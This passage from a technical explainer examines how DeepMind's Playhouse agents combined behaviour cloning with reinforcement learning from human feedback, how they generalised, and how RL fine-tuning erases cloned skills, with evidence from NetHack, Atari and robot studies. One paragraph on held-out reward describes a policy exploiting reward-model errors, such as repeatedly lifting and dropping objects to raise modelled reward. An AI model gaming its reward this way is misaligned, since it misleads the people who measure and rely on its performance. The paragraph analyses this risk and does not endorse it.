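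The reason speaking needed a penalty in addition to the BC term is less clear. Solvers may speak so rarely in the recordings that cloning has few examples of when to start. Reinforcement learning can also easily make a solver talkative by accident, since a single decision controls all speech.

### A worked update

The loss weights suggest that imitation outweighs reinforcement learning by 2 to 1 for movement and by 50 to 1 for language. The actual gradients can have quite different proportions. To see this, it helps to look at the last stage of the policy, where the network gives each possible action a raw score called a logit and converts these scores into probabilities. Raising an action's logit makes it more probable. The derivative of an action's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability:

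$$\frac{\partial \ln \pi(a)}{\partial z_a} = 1 - \pi(a).$$

If the person grabbed a cup at one step of the human recordings and the policy gives grabbing a probability of 0.25, the BC term pushes the logit for grabbing up with a strength of 1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.75.

Suppose that in a rollout step the policy chose an action with probability 0.6, and the advantage is 0.8, as in the V-trace example. If the V-trace weight is 1, reinforcement learning pushes that action's logit up with a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16. An advantage of −0.8 would push it down by the same amount.

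The table adds the same calculation for language, and a second human step where the policy already agrees with the person.

| Step | Movement | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Human recording, human's action has probability 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Human recording, human's action has probability 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Rollout, chosen action has probability 0.6, advantage 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.032 |

For movement, imitation has nearly five times as strong an effect on the policy as reinforcement learning when the policy gives the human's action a low probability, but less than a third as strong an effect when that probability is high. For language, imitation has the stronger effect in both cases, by a factor of about 117 when the probability is low and about 8 when it is high.

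### Why the loss weights are not gradient sizes

The pushes from imitation also partly cancel out. Suppose people in some situation grab the cup 70% of the time, and the policy has learned to do so with probability 0.7. Each recording of a grab pushes the logit for grabbing up by 0.3, and each recording of another action pushes it down by 0.7. These pushes average to zero over many recordings. The BC term therefore has little net effect on a well-trained clone until something else moves the policy away from human behaviour.

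The strength of reinforcement learning relative to behaviour cloning depends on the scale of the reward model's outputs. If every utility doubled, the advantages and the reinforcement learning gradients would also double once the value head had adjusted, even with the weight of 0.5 unchanged. The balance between the two can also vary from one event to another, because the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry loss gives larger rewards to events that raters mark more predictably.

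Language is also rare in the data. In the 2020 recordings, only about one step in 2,000 contained any language. The group raised this to about six in 2,000 by spreading the words of each sentence over successive steps, and gave language a cloning weight of 50. Even with a large weight, a rare event can contribute only a modest share of the total gradient. This is also a reason not to read too much into the 50 to 1 ratio in the 2022 agent, although its language policy gets a training signal at every step from the decision whether to speak.

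The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, alters the balance again. The team used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. Because Adam divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, multiplying the whole loss by ten would change almost nothing. With the team's settings, the average extends over roughly the last thousand updates.

This scaling can put rare signals at a disadvantage. Suppose a network weight receives a language gradient of size 1 in only one update out of 100, and no other gradient. The running average of its squared gradients is 0.01, the square root of that is 0.1, and Adam makes the language update ten times larger. If movement also contributes a gradient of about size 1 to the same weight in every update, the square root is about 1 and Adam does not enlarge the language update. The 2020 group suggested this kind of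 competition as one of several possible reasons why simple cloning had produced very poor language, but did not run experiments to separate them.

The balance between the terms also changes during training. By the end of the 2021 agent's training, the cloning loss for movement had levelled off, while language had started to overfit the recordings. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* notes that the losses interact in unknown ways. Determining how strongly each term affects the 2022 agent would require measuring the gradients during training.

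### Different situations, shared weights

If a situation appeared equally often in the recordings and the rollouts, the two losses would reach a compromise. Let $h$ be the share of people who grab the cup, $p$ the policy's probability of grabbing it, and $\Delta$ the difference in advantage between grabbing and not grabbing. With the movement weights, the average pushes on the logit balance when

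$$(h-p) + 0.5\,p(1-p)\,\Delta = 0.$$

If 70% of people grab the cup and grabbing is better by 0.8, the policy settles on grabbing it about 77% of the time. With the language weights, the same difference would raise that only to 70.3%. Reinforcement learning alone would keep pushing it towards 100%.

In practice, the two losses rarely apply to the same situation. The BC term covers what the human solver saw, and reinforcement learning covers what the policy sees during its own rollouts. Setter replay makes these similar at first, because each rollout begins in a recorded house with a recorded instruction. But if the policy drops the duck behind the sofa, where no human solver ever dropped it, there is no human action to copy. Only the reward directly affects the policy's behaviour there, and the BC term can influence it only through the shared weights.

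The two terms influence each other. An update that makes the policy better at reaching behind the sofa may also change how it picks up a duck in the middle of the room, and the BC term counteracts that change if it makes the human's actions less probable. The 2020 experiments suggest that the BC term does not fully counteract such changes. Agents trained with both cloning and a learned reward did better on scripted tasks than agents trained without the reward, but were worse at predicting what people did in recordings kept out of training.

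## How the agents performed on training instructions and on new ones

DeepMind's team tested its 2022 agents in live sessions with people, on recorded scenarios and on small automatic tasks. The agent trained with both cloning and reinforcement learning did better on all three than the one trained by cloning alone.

### Live sessions

In each five-minute live session, a person plays the setter and the agent plays the solver. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that setters gave an average of 3.5 instructions per session and judged each interaction a success or a failure. The combined agent succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the cloned agent. The paper gives this as 93% of the human success rate in some places and 92% in others, so human solvers must have succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time.

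The combined agent also finished sooner, particularly on instructions that involved movement. Discounting later rewards may explain part of this. A reward loses a third of its value if it comes ten steps later, so reinforcement learning favours a solver that goes straight to the duck. Cloning also copies the pauses in the human recordings.

Live scores depend on what people choose to ask. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), a companion paper by the same team, notes that people give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. This would help the cloned agent, so the gap on identical instructions may be wider than the gap in live scores. Live testing is also slow. The companion paper's evaluations took about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours of play.

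### The Standardised Test Suite

The team built the Standardised Test Suite to put every agent in the same situations and to reduce the human time needed for evaluation. Each scenario begins with a replay of a recorded session, in which the solver's avatar repeats the original solver's actions. At a chosen point, such as just after the instruction, the agent takes over. Human raters later watch the result and mark the first success or failure. The suite needs about a sixth as much human time as live sessions.

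The 2022 comparison used 162 scenarios, and each agent attempted each one ten times. The scenarios came from sessions in which people set out to ask for things they expected the agent to find hard. One person asked for a triangle of white objects next to white furniture, and another asked the agent to touch the red lamp with the blue one. A few requests, such as eating two fruits, have no obvious solution for an agent that can only move, grab and speak.

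The combined agent scored significantly higher than the cloned agent of the same size (71 million parameters), and it also beat a cloned agent with 165 million. The choice of scenarios may have favoured the combined agent, because people had devised the hard requests while playing with agents trained by imitation. Any such bias would be opposite to the one in live sessions, and the combined agent did better in both tests.

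The suite is a fairly good substitute for live testing. Across a range of earlier agents, the rank correlation between suite scores and live scores was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation with live scores was 0.64 for scripted tasks and only 0.46 for the probability that agents gave to human actions in held-out recordings. The cloning loss is therefore a weak guide to how well an agent serves people.

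The suite cannot test two-way dialogue or handing over an object, because the setter stands still once the agent takes over. Raters also make mistakes. Their accuracy on reference episodes is close to 90%. If they misjudge one success in ten and one failure in ten, a true 20-point difference in success rate would be measured as 16 points. Some questions are also easy to guess. An agent without vision did reasonably well at question answering by giving common answers, but it failed almost completely at following instructions.

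### Scripted tasks and model size

The team's scripted tasks, or probes, have fixed wording, and a program checks the result. In the six probes, the agent must go to an object, lift an object, put one object next to another, name a colour, count objects or say whether something is in the room. The combined agent beat the cloned agent on all six, including the version with 165 million parameters.

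The clearest comparison comes from the Position probe, in which the solver puts one object next to another. The cloned agent stopped improving on this task after about 700,000 updates. The team then continued one run with cloning alone and added reinforcement learning to another. Success stayed flat with cloning alone and roughly doubled with reinforcement learning added, so longer training by itself does not explain the gain.

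The team also trained agents with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters. The combined agent did better than the cloned one at every size and improved with each increase in size. The starting clone, the reward model and the final policy all grew together, so these runs do not show whether the gains from size came from a more capable policy or a more accurate reward.

Reinforcement learning helped more with movement than with answering questions. This may be partly because the loss weights favour imitation much more strongly for language than for movement, although that is a conjecture.

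### Two rounds of tower building

Reward models are most reliable near the behaviour that people have rated, so the team tried collecting new judgements after reinforcement learning had changed the policy. They limited this experiment to building towers. Setters received a prompt to ask for a tower and chose the details, such as which objects to use and where to build it.

The team first recorded 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, had people mark them, and used the marks to train a reward model and then a new agent. They then recorded 66,000 more episodes with the new agent, added the new marks to the old ones and repeated the training. Both rounds started from the cloned agent's weights. On held-out tower scenarios, each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than people.

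The second reward model had the advantage of training on the improved agent's behaviour, but it also had more than twice as many rated episodes as the first. Collecting the extra 66,000 episodes with the original clone would have separated these two effects.

An agent can also beat the average human score without matching a skilled player. On the original test suite, people averaged about 73%, while expert players could get close to 100%. Some players handled the controls badly or misread the instructions, and some raters failed attempts for minor faults.

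### No run without the BC term

All these comparisons are between cloning alone and cloning plus reinforcement learning. The team reports no run that starts from the cloned agent and drops the BC term, so the gains support adding reinforcement learning but don't show whether keeping the BC term helps. Without it, the agent might have lost its skills or done even better.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* made a similar comparison in 2020. Human raters watched agents respond to replayed instructions from held-out episodes. They judged 37% of attempts successful for an agent trained by cloning with additional losses for recognising objects and language. The success rate was 47% for an agent that also received a learned reward for behaving like a person, and 57% when training also included setter replay. All three agents kept the cloning loss.

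The combined agent of 2022 also benefited from the raters' marks, which the cloned agent never had. The larger clone's extra parameters could not make up for this, but more demonstrations might have helped. In 2020, each doubling of the recordings raised scores on the scripted tasks by about the same amount. The 2022 results do not show whether people would have achieved more by spending the same effort on recording demonstrations.

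### Reward on held-out episodes

During reinforcement learning, the 2022 team tracked the average modelled reward per episode on training episodes and on held-out ones. The two curves rose together and stayed close, so the team concluded that the agents were not overfitting to the training episodes and instructions.

Setter replay makes memorisation possible, because the policy can be trained on the same recorded episode more than once. It could learn, for example, that a particular opening view means the requested duck is behind the sofa. It would then earn more reward on the training episodes than on the held-out ones, where that association doesn't help. The similar curves are good evidence that this did not happen much.

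The held-out instructions are new only in a limited sense. They come from the same data collection as the training instructions and concern houses with the same kinds of furniture and toys. For sessions with agents, the team used 25 prompts, such as asking the other player to count something, and ten modifiers, such as referring to objects by colour. An agent given a held-out request to lift a red boat may have trained on thousands of requests to lift something, including some for red boats. The comparison therefore doesn't test how agents handle kinds of request that no setter made during training.

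The other limitation is that the same reward model scores both sets of episodes. Write $\hat R$ for the modelled reward, $R$ for the reward that a perfect judge would give, and $e$ for the difference between them. Over the course of training,

$$\Delta \hat R = \Delta R + \Delta e.$$

Comparing modelled reward on training and held-out episodes can detect memorised episodes but not over-optimisation of the reward model. If both curves rise by 2 points, behaviour may have improved by 2 points, or by only 0.5 while the reward model's error grew by 1.5. If the reward model wrongly rewards the solver for repeatedly lifting and dropping objects, the policy can do that in any house, so modelled reward would rise equally in both sets of episodes.

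The human evaluations partly fill this gap, because people also found the final agent better. But the evaluations do not show how much of the rise in modelled reward was a real improvement, or whether an earlier version of the agent would have been even better. To find out, people would have to judge copies of the agent saved at several points during training.

### Agents that practised on narrower instructions

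The agents that the 2022 team rewarded using scripted checks did well on the six scripted tasks but poorly on the 162 scenarios taken from sessions with people. The team suggested that these agents could not generalise from the scripts, which had fixed wording and few goals, to the variety of human requests.

The paper also labels these agents BC+RL, which implies that their training still included the cloning loss on human recordings. If so, imitating people following natural instructions did not make up for practising on unnatural ones.

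The solvers that practised with cloned setters had a milder version of the problem and fell behind only on the hard scenarios. Judged by live sessions alone, the two kinds of practice would have seemed equally good. The difficulty of the test can affect whether an agent seems to have overfitted to its training instructions.

### Withholding instructions and objects

In 2020, the group tested generalisation more directly by varying the training data. They separated the instructions containing "put", "position" or "place" from the others, then trained agents on an eighth, a quarter, a half or all of these positional instructions, either alone or together with all the other instructions. The agents learned from behaviour cloning, additional losses and a learned reward for human-like behaviour.

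An agent trained on an eighth of the positional instructions and all the other data reached 60% of full performance on the Position task, while one trained on that eighth alone reached 7%. The first agent also did better than one trained on all the positional instructions and nothing else. Learning to lift, find and name things evidently helps an agent learn to put one thing next to another.

This experiment made one type of instruction scarce but did not remove it. An eighth of the positional data still contains many examples of what "put" means. The results therefore show that agents need fewer examples of a task when they also learn related ones, which is a weaker finding than success on a task with no examples.

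In a second experiment, the researchers completely removed one randomly chosen combination of object and colour, orange ducks, from the training data. They excluded all 23,000 episodes in which an orange duck appeared, whether or not anyone mentioned it. Other orange objects and ducks of other colours stayed in. The agent then had to lift an orange duck from among ducks of other colours, or name the colour of an orange duck. It did almost as well as an agent trained on all the data.

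The group expected similar results for other combinations but tested only this one. The agent had also seen both halves of the combination many times. A new verb or spatial relation would be a harder test, because the agent could not work out its meaning as easily from familiar parts.

The 2020 work also included a check that the tests depended on the instructions. A cloned agent that received no text succeeded in fewer than 5% of episodes, since a solver in a room full of objects rarely does what the setter wants by accident.

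### Prompt overfitting in language-model agents

Aissi, Romac and colleagues later found clear overfitting when reinforcement learning used only one way of presenting the task (*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, 2024). They trained language models to act in two text-based worlds, one where the agent moves around a grid and one where it does household tasks. At each step, the model reads a prompt with its goal, its possible actions, what it can see and what it is carrying.

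They wrote this information in four formats. The first put the items on separate lines, the second changed their order, the third used tags like those in a web page, and the fourth was ordinary prose. The agents learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The reward came from the environment, and there was no BC term.

Before training, the models succeeded at the household tasks at most 45% of the time. After training on the first format, the models with 78 million and 780 million parameters succeeded more than 90% of the time with that format. Their success rate fell by over 30% when Aissi and colleagues switched to the prose version. It fell similarly in the grid world with the tagged version. Models with 2.7 and 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

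Much of what the agents gained from reinforcement learning did not carry over to other formats, but it did not necessarily make them worse with those formats, since an agent that fell 30 points from 90% would still be above its starting level. The models' internal representations were already grouped by format before training. Two different situations in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99, while the same situation in two formats had about 0.4 to 0.55. Reinforcement learning hardly changed these figures.

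Training on all four formats made success more even, but lowered the best scores. Aissi and colleagues also tried training with reward on the first format alone and adding a contrastive loss across all four. Let $z_i(s)$ be the network's internal representation of situation $s$ in format $i$. The loss has the form

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \|z_i(s)-z_j(s)\|^2 - \|z_i(s)-z_i(s')\|^2 + 1\right).$$

The loss is zero only when the squared distance between two formats of the same situation is at least 1 less than the squared distance between two different situations in the same format. For example, the loss is 2 if these squared distances are 3 and 2, and zero if they are 0.5 and 2.

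The table shows success at the household tasks with a fifth format that neither group of agents had seen in training.

| Model size | Reward training on four formats | Reward training on one format, with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| 78 million | 77% | 92% |
| 780 million | 80% | 86% |
| 1.3 billion | 66% | 76% |

The contrastive loss also improved the answers to questions about the environment. Accuracy at counting objects was 9% before training, 13% after reinforcement learning on one format, 25% after training on four, and 52% with the contrastive loss.

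These results are consistent with the Playhouse curves. The Playhouse policy practised on instructions that many people had worded freely, while Aissi and colleagues' agents practised on a single format. Those agents would also have looked fine on held-out goals in that format. The Playhouse team's contrastive loss has a different purpose, which is to match text to images rather than different wordings to each other.

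### New wordings for robots

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared imitation and reinforcement learning more directly. They used OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which is a network first trained on images and text and then trained to turn a camera image and an instruction into robot actions. The task was to pick up an object with a simulated arm and put it on a yellow plate.

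One policy learned by imitation from 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion-planning program. The other started from a model adapted on 140 demonstrations and then learned with PPO, without a behaviour-cloning term. A script gave it a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it correctly. The training instructions all had the form "put X on Y", and the tests included 16 other templates, such as "X on the Y, please".

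| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New wording | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| Choice of two familiar objects | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| Choice of two new objects | 29.7% | 57.8% |
| New starting position of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% |

When the instructions were reworded, the imitation policy lost 11 points and the reinforcement learning policy lost 5, so training on a single template did not make the reinforcement learning policy especially sensitive to wording. This also shows that reinforcement learning can improve results on reworded instructions without a behaviour cloning term, at least when the reward is accurate and the task is narrow.

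However, the wording test had only one object and one plate on the table, so a robot that ignored the instruction could still do the right thing. The tests with two objects are more informative because the robot has to use the instruction to choose between them. With two familiar objects, grasp accuracy was almost the same for imitation (80%) and reinforcement learning (82%), so the difference in overall success (61.5% against 75%) must have come mainly from what happened after the grasp.

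The largest gain was for new starting positions of the arm, which test movement and not language. Reinforcement learning also helped movement most in the Playhouse. Liu and colleagues point out that their reinforcement learning policy covered a wider area and more gripper orientations during training, while the demonstrations followed the motion planner's narrow paths. In a follow-up on the same benchmark, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026), a policy trained with a temporary BC term scored 0.73 on the language tests, compared with 0.75 for PPO alone after twice as much practice.

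In *Many Ways to Succeed*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at how reinforcement learning changes the variety of a robot's behaviour. As one model's success rate rose from 41% to 75%, its attempts became more alike overall, but its successful attempts became more varied. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to reduce a policy to one fixed routine. They then added a reward for succeeding in unusual ways. Average success under conditions not used in training rose from 48.1% to 53.4% for that model, and from 71.1% to 73.1% for a stronger one.

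### When a policy can ignore the instruction

Robot tests can easily overstate how well a model follows instructions. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model that was trained without instructions and acted on images alone. It succeeded at 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received the instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image was usually enough to identify the task. A good score on held-out episodes of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a policy understands language. The agent without text failed in the Playhouse, which shows that images there don't usually reveal the task.

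Even policies that respond to language can fail when an instruction is reworded. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used robot model, on turning on a stove. It succeeded every time when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". They also searched for the best wording of each instruction, which nearly closed a 21-point gap between tasks like those in training and unfamiliar ones. Many of the failures were therefore due to the wording of the instructions rather than a lack of skill.

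Two other studies suggest where these failures originate. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined ten tasks set in the same scene, so only the instruction identified the task. After the instructions were reworded, the language part of the network still represented the right task, but the part that produces actions mishandled it. According to *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), altered instructions often lead a robot to competently carry out the wrong task from its demonstrations.

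Training on more varied wording helps models follow reworded instructions. A common robot benchmark, LIBERO, trains and tests each model on the same ten sentences. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction lowered one model's score by 38 points. After about an hour of further training on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions, the model no longer lost points and instead gained 2. A control model given the same extra training with the original sentences still lost 32 points.

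Averages can hide how much success depends on wording, though. Watts and Cui found that a small change in wording could still shift the success rate of a model trained on reworded instructions by up to 61 points. They reduced the problem without retraining by having a language model rewrite each instruction according to ten to twenty rules derived from wordings that worked. This raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate on its training tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%.

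A model can therefore overfit to instructions even without reinforcement learning, if the demonstrations it learns from have little variety in their instructions. This also limits what a BC term can do, because it trains the policy only on the instructions in its recordings. The Playhouse recordings contain hundreds of thousands of different instructions, whereas a BC term on the LIBERO demonstrations would repeat the same ten.

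One way to avoid this is to take the imitation data from a broader source than the task itself. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes robot models that rely less on the instruction after extensive training on a narrow benchmark. It proposes mixing in data from the model's earlier, more general training, chosen for similarity to the new task.

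## How reinforcement learning erases skills the agent had copied

Reinforcement learning trains a policy only on the situations it reaches in its own rollouts. A cloned policy usually has skills for other situations too, and it can lose them before it reaches those situations. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found that this loss is common and can cancel most of the benefit of a good starting policy.

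### Near and far states

Wołczyk and colleagues divide a task's states, meaning the situations the agent can be in, into those near the start and those far from it. The agent can reach the far states only by passing through the near ones. In a video game, for example, an agent that cannot yet finish the first level practises only on that level and gets no practice in the far states of later levels.

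Each update changes weights that the network uses on every level. If a change improves play on the first level, reinforcement learning keeps it, even if it ruins play on level five. No rollout reaches level five yet, so the damage doesn't affect the reward. When the agent gets there, it may have to learn the level again. This can happen even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

The researchers also built an example small enough to work out by hand. An agent on a line has to walk right from its home to an apple, then left to get back. Its reward is 1 for each step in the correct direction and -1 for each step in the wrong one. It observes one number $o$, which is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back. The policy has two weights, $w$ and $b$, and steps right with probability $\sigma(wo+b)$. The weight $w$ lets the agent behave differently on the two legs, while $b$ affects both legs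 equally.

Suppose $c$ is 0.1, both weights start at zero, and the agent first practises only the way back, until it steps left 95% of the time. The observation is so small that this training changes $b$ ten times as much as $w$, and the agent would now step left about 95% of the time on the way out as well. It then practises the way out until it steps right 95% of the time. Whenever an update raises $wo+b$ on the way out by 1, it also raises it on the way back by

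$$\frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2} = 0.98.$$

The agent ends up stepping right 94% of the time on the way back, so it has lost the skill it started with. If $c$ were 1, the ratio would be zero and the agent's behaviour on the way back would not change.

In simulations by Wołczyk and colleagues, the agent forgot more when $c$ was smaller. It also forgot more when the apple was farther away, because it took longer to reach the apple and start practising the way back.

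### Two gaps

An agent can have skills in far states that it cannot yet reach for two common reasons.

In a state coverage gap, the agent has learned the later part of a task but not the beginning. Wołczyk and colleagues simulated a robot that could already pick up a cylinder and put it somewhere else, and gave it a new task that required opening a drawer first. The robot forgot how to handle the cylinder while it was still learning to open the drawer, and then struggled to relearn that skill.

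In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent has copied an expert who can do the whole task, but it performs slightly worse than the expert. Its errors compound, so it seldom gets far. For example, a clone of a strong player of the dungeon game NetHack rarely leaves the first level, even though the expert's games go much deeper. Reinforcement learning then improves the clone's play on the first level but damages the skills it had copied for later levels.

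The 2022 Playhouse agent began as a clone, so it was at risk from the imperfect cloning gap. An agent that keeps dropping the second block of a tower rarely gets to place the fourth, which makes that a far state, and reinforcement learning can erase the skill before the agent gets to practise it. The problem was probably milder than in NetHack, because cloned Playhouse agents already carried out most instructions.

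### Losses that protect old skills

Wołczyk and colleagues tested several ways of preventing this. Two of them use the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_*$, which stays frozen, to the current policy $\pi_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)], \qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)].$$

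The two losses differ only in where the states $s$ come from. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$, which the researchers call behavioural cloning, the states come from a store $\mathcal{B}$ of old data, which can include far states. This loss is close to the Playhouse BC term, except that the policy learns to match the frozen policy's probabilities rather than people's actions. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}}$, which the researchers call kickstarting, the states come from the agent's current rollouts. This loss is a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen reference policy.

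They also tried penalising changes to individual weights, with a larger penalty for weights that mattered more to the old skills.

### NetHack

NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so an agent has to learn general skills rather than memorise a route. The starting policy was trained on 115 billion steps of play to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program. It scored 5,218 points on average, the best result for a neural network at the time. Wołczyk and colleagues trained it further with PPO, using increases in the game's score as the reward, and tested the final agents over 1,000 games.

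| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| Reinforcement learning from the clone | 647 | 1.02 |
| The same, with a penalty on weight changes | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| The same, with replayed BC | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| The same, with a KL penalty on the agent's own states | 10,588 | 2.66 |

The clone lost nearly nine-tenths of its score during reinforcement learning without protection against forgetting, and finished slightly below an agent that had started from random weights. With the KL penalty, its score doubled.

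An untrained value head is unlikely to have caused the collapse, because the researchers first trained the head for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen. However, the runs with a protective loss also left out the entropy bonus, so the protective loss may not explain the whole difference between the runs.

To measure forgetting directly, the researchers had AutoAscend play to a chosen part of the dungeon, saved the game and let the agent take over. They prepared 200 saved games for level 4 and 200 for Sokoban, a side branch with a box-pushing puzzle. On level 4, both replayed BC and the KL penalty consistently improved the agent's score. Solving the Sokoban puzzle brings no immediate reward, but it unlocks equipment that helps later. The agent trained with neither method forgot how to solve it. The agent with the KL penalty also struggled to retain this skill, because its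 early rollouts never reached Sokoban. Replayed BC preserved the skill by training the agent on AutoAscend's games.

In full games, however, the agent with replayed BC scored zero on Sokoban. It probably rarely reached Sokoban, since it got only to level 1.7 on average. Preserving a skill for a distant state is of little use if the agent does not also learn to reach that state.

Later agents have surpassed these scores. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports that agents trained by hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a policy chooses among lower-level policies, kept improving over 30 billion samples. They scored much higher with the Monk, the only character that Wołczyk and colleagues tested, than with two others. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) reports that an agent running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25,822 in one game, which is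 not an average but is well above the 2024 figure. The 2024 result that still matters is the difference between training with and without protection.

### Montezuma's Revenge and a robot with four tasks

The other two experiments began with a state coverage gap. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player moves through a series of rooms full of traps. Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent to play from Room 7 onwards and then had it play the whole game from Room 1. While the agent was learning the earlier rooms, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. The agent began to reach Room 7 after about 20 million steps, and its success rate there then partly recovered.

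With replayed BC, success in Room 7 stayed close to its starting level, and the agent scored more in the full game. It also visited a wider variety of rooms, so the agent trained without replayed BC seems to have lost some of its ability to explore as well. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three other starting rooms, replayed BC raised the score each time, although it did not prevent the initial drop in Room 14.

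In the robot task, a simulated arm has to hammer in a nail, push an object to a given place, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall. The starting policy always succeeded at the last two stages but had never practised the first two. With replayed BC, the robot learned to complete all four stages in 80% of episodes, which requires about 95% success at each stage. Without protection against forgetting, starting from this policy was hardly better than starting from random weights.

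After 100,000 steps of unprotected training, success at the last stage had already fallen to zero, although the policy still gave a high probability to some of the right actions. Partial forgetting can make an agent fail because a few wrong actions can take it into states where the right actions it has retained no longer help.

Two variations of the robot task support this explanation. When Wołczyk and colleagues put the familiar stages first, the robot forgot nothing, and unprotected training worked as well as the protected versions or slightly better. When they put more unfamiliar stages before the familiar ones, the starting policy helped less. They measured its benefit by

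$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0},$$

where $A$ is the agent's success rate averaged over the whole of training, and $A_0$ is the same average for an agent that started from random weights. If $A$ is 0.7 and $A_0$ is 0.4, the forward transfer is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the starting policy gave no benefit, and 1 means that the agent succeeded throughout.

The table gives the results for pushing an object around a wall.

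| Unfamiliar stages placed first | No protection | Penalty on weight changes | Replayed BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The figures without protection are uncertain (the first could be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.43), but all are far below those for replayed BC. A single unfamiliar stage removed most of the benefit.

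Replay needed little data. The team normally stored 10,000 samples from the familiar stages, but 100 were enough to keep the skills usable, although performance dropped more early in training. Making the network larger did not reliably reduce forgetting. However, the robot networks had at most four layers of 1,024 units, and the team tested no model with more than a billion parameters. Large language models may behave differently, since *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that they forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning.

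### Why different losses won

A KL penalty on the agent's own states failed completely in both *Montezuma's Revenge* and the robot task. The frozen policy had not been trained on the opening states, so its behaviour there was of little use, but the penalty still pushes the agent to copy it. The robot, for example, would be penalised for swinging the hammer differently from a policy that was never trained with one. The penalty also does nothing to preserve the agent's skills in the far states until the agent reaches them.

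Replayed BC avoids both problems. Its stored states all come from the part of the task the policy had already mastered, so it directly preserves the agent's behaviour in the far states while leaving its behaviour near the start free to change.

In NetHack, the frozen policy was a reasonable player from the first move, so penalising the agent for moving away from it did no harm. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that preventing forgetting in the states the agent visited was enough. As the agent got deeper into the dungeon, the penalty began to apply there too. Replayed BC covered only the situations in AutoAscend's games, and a weaker player often gets into different ones.

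In NetHack, the weight of the KL penalty also halved about every 35,000 training steps, while the weight of replayed BC stayed constant. The agent with the KL penalty was therefore freer to depart from the clone later in training, which may explain part of its lead. The researchers recommend trying both losses when it is unclear which gap applies.

### What happens without the old data

Continuing behaviour cloning during reinforcement learning protects old skills only as long as it uses the old data. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) discarded the original data when reinforcement learning began, but kept applying the cloning loss to the agent's own recent experience. Stopping the cloning loss and freezing the cloned model worked better overall across 35 simulated tasks.

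In a task with two cubes, the final success rate was 40% when cloning continued throughout and 85% when it stopped immediately. In a task where a four-legged robot moves a ball, the rates were 19% and 71%. Making the cloning loss ten times weaker or ten times stronger did not prevent the collapse. The agent was copying its own narrow behaviour, which made its next experience even narrower.

The frozen model continued to guide the agent. In one of the algorithms, it proposed several actions, and a separate network, still learning from reward, chose the one with the highest estimated value. This worked only when the frozen model could represent several different good actions in the same situation. A simpler model, whose proposals all clustered around one action, failed.

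These results show that how well a cloning loss protects copied skills depends on the data it is trained on. They are not evidence against the Playhouse BC term, which continued to use the original human recordings.

### Forgetting in Minecraft

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar problem in the game Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). They cloned a policy from about 70,000 hours of online videos, using a second network to infer the players' key presses and mouse movements. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. This takes many steps, including chopping wood, making wooden and stone tools, smelting iron and finding diamonds. The agent received a reward for each item along the way.

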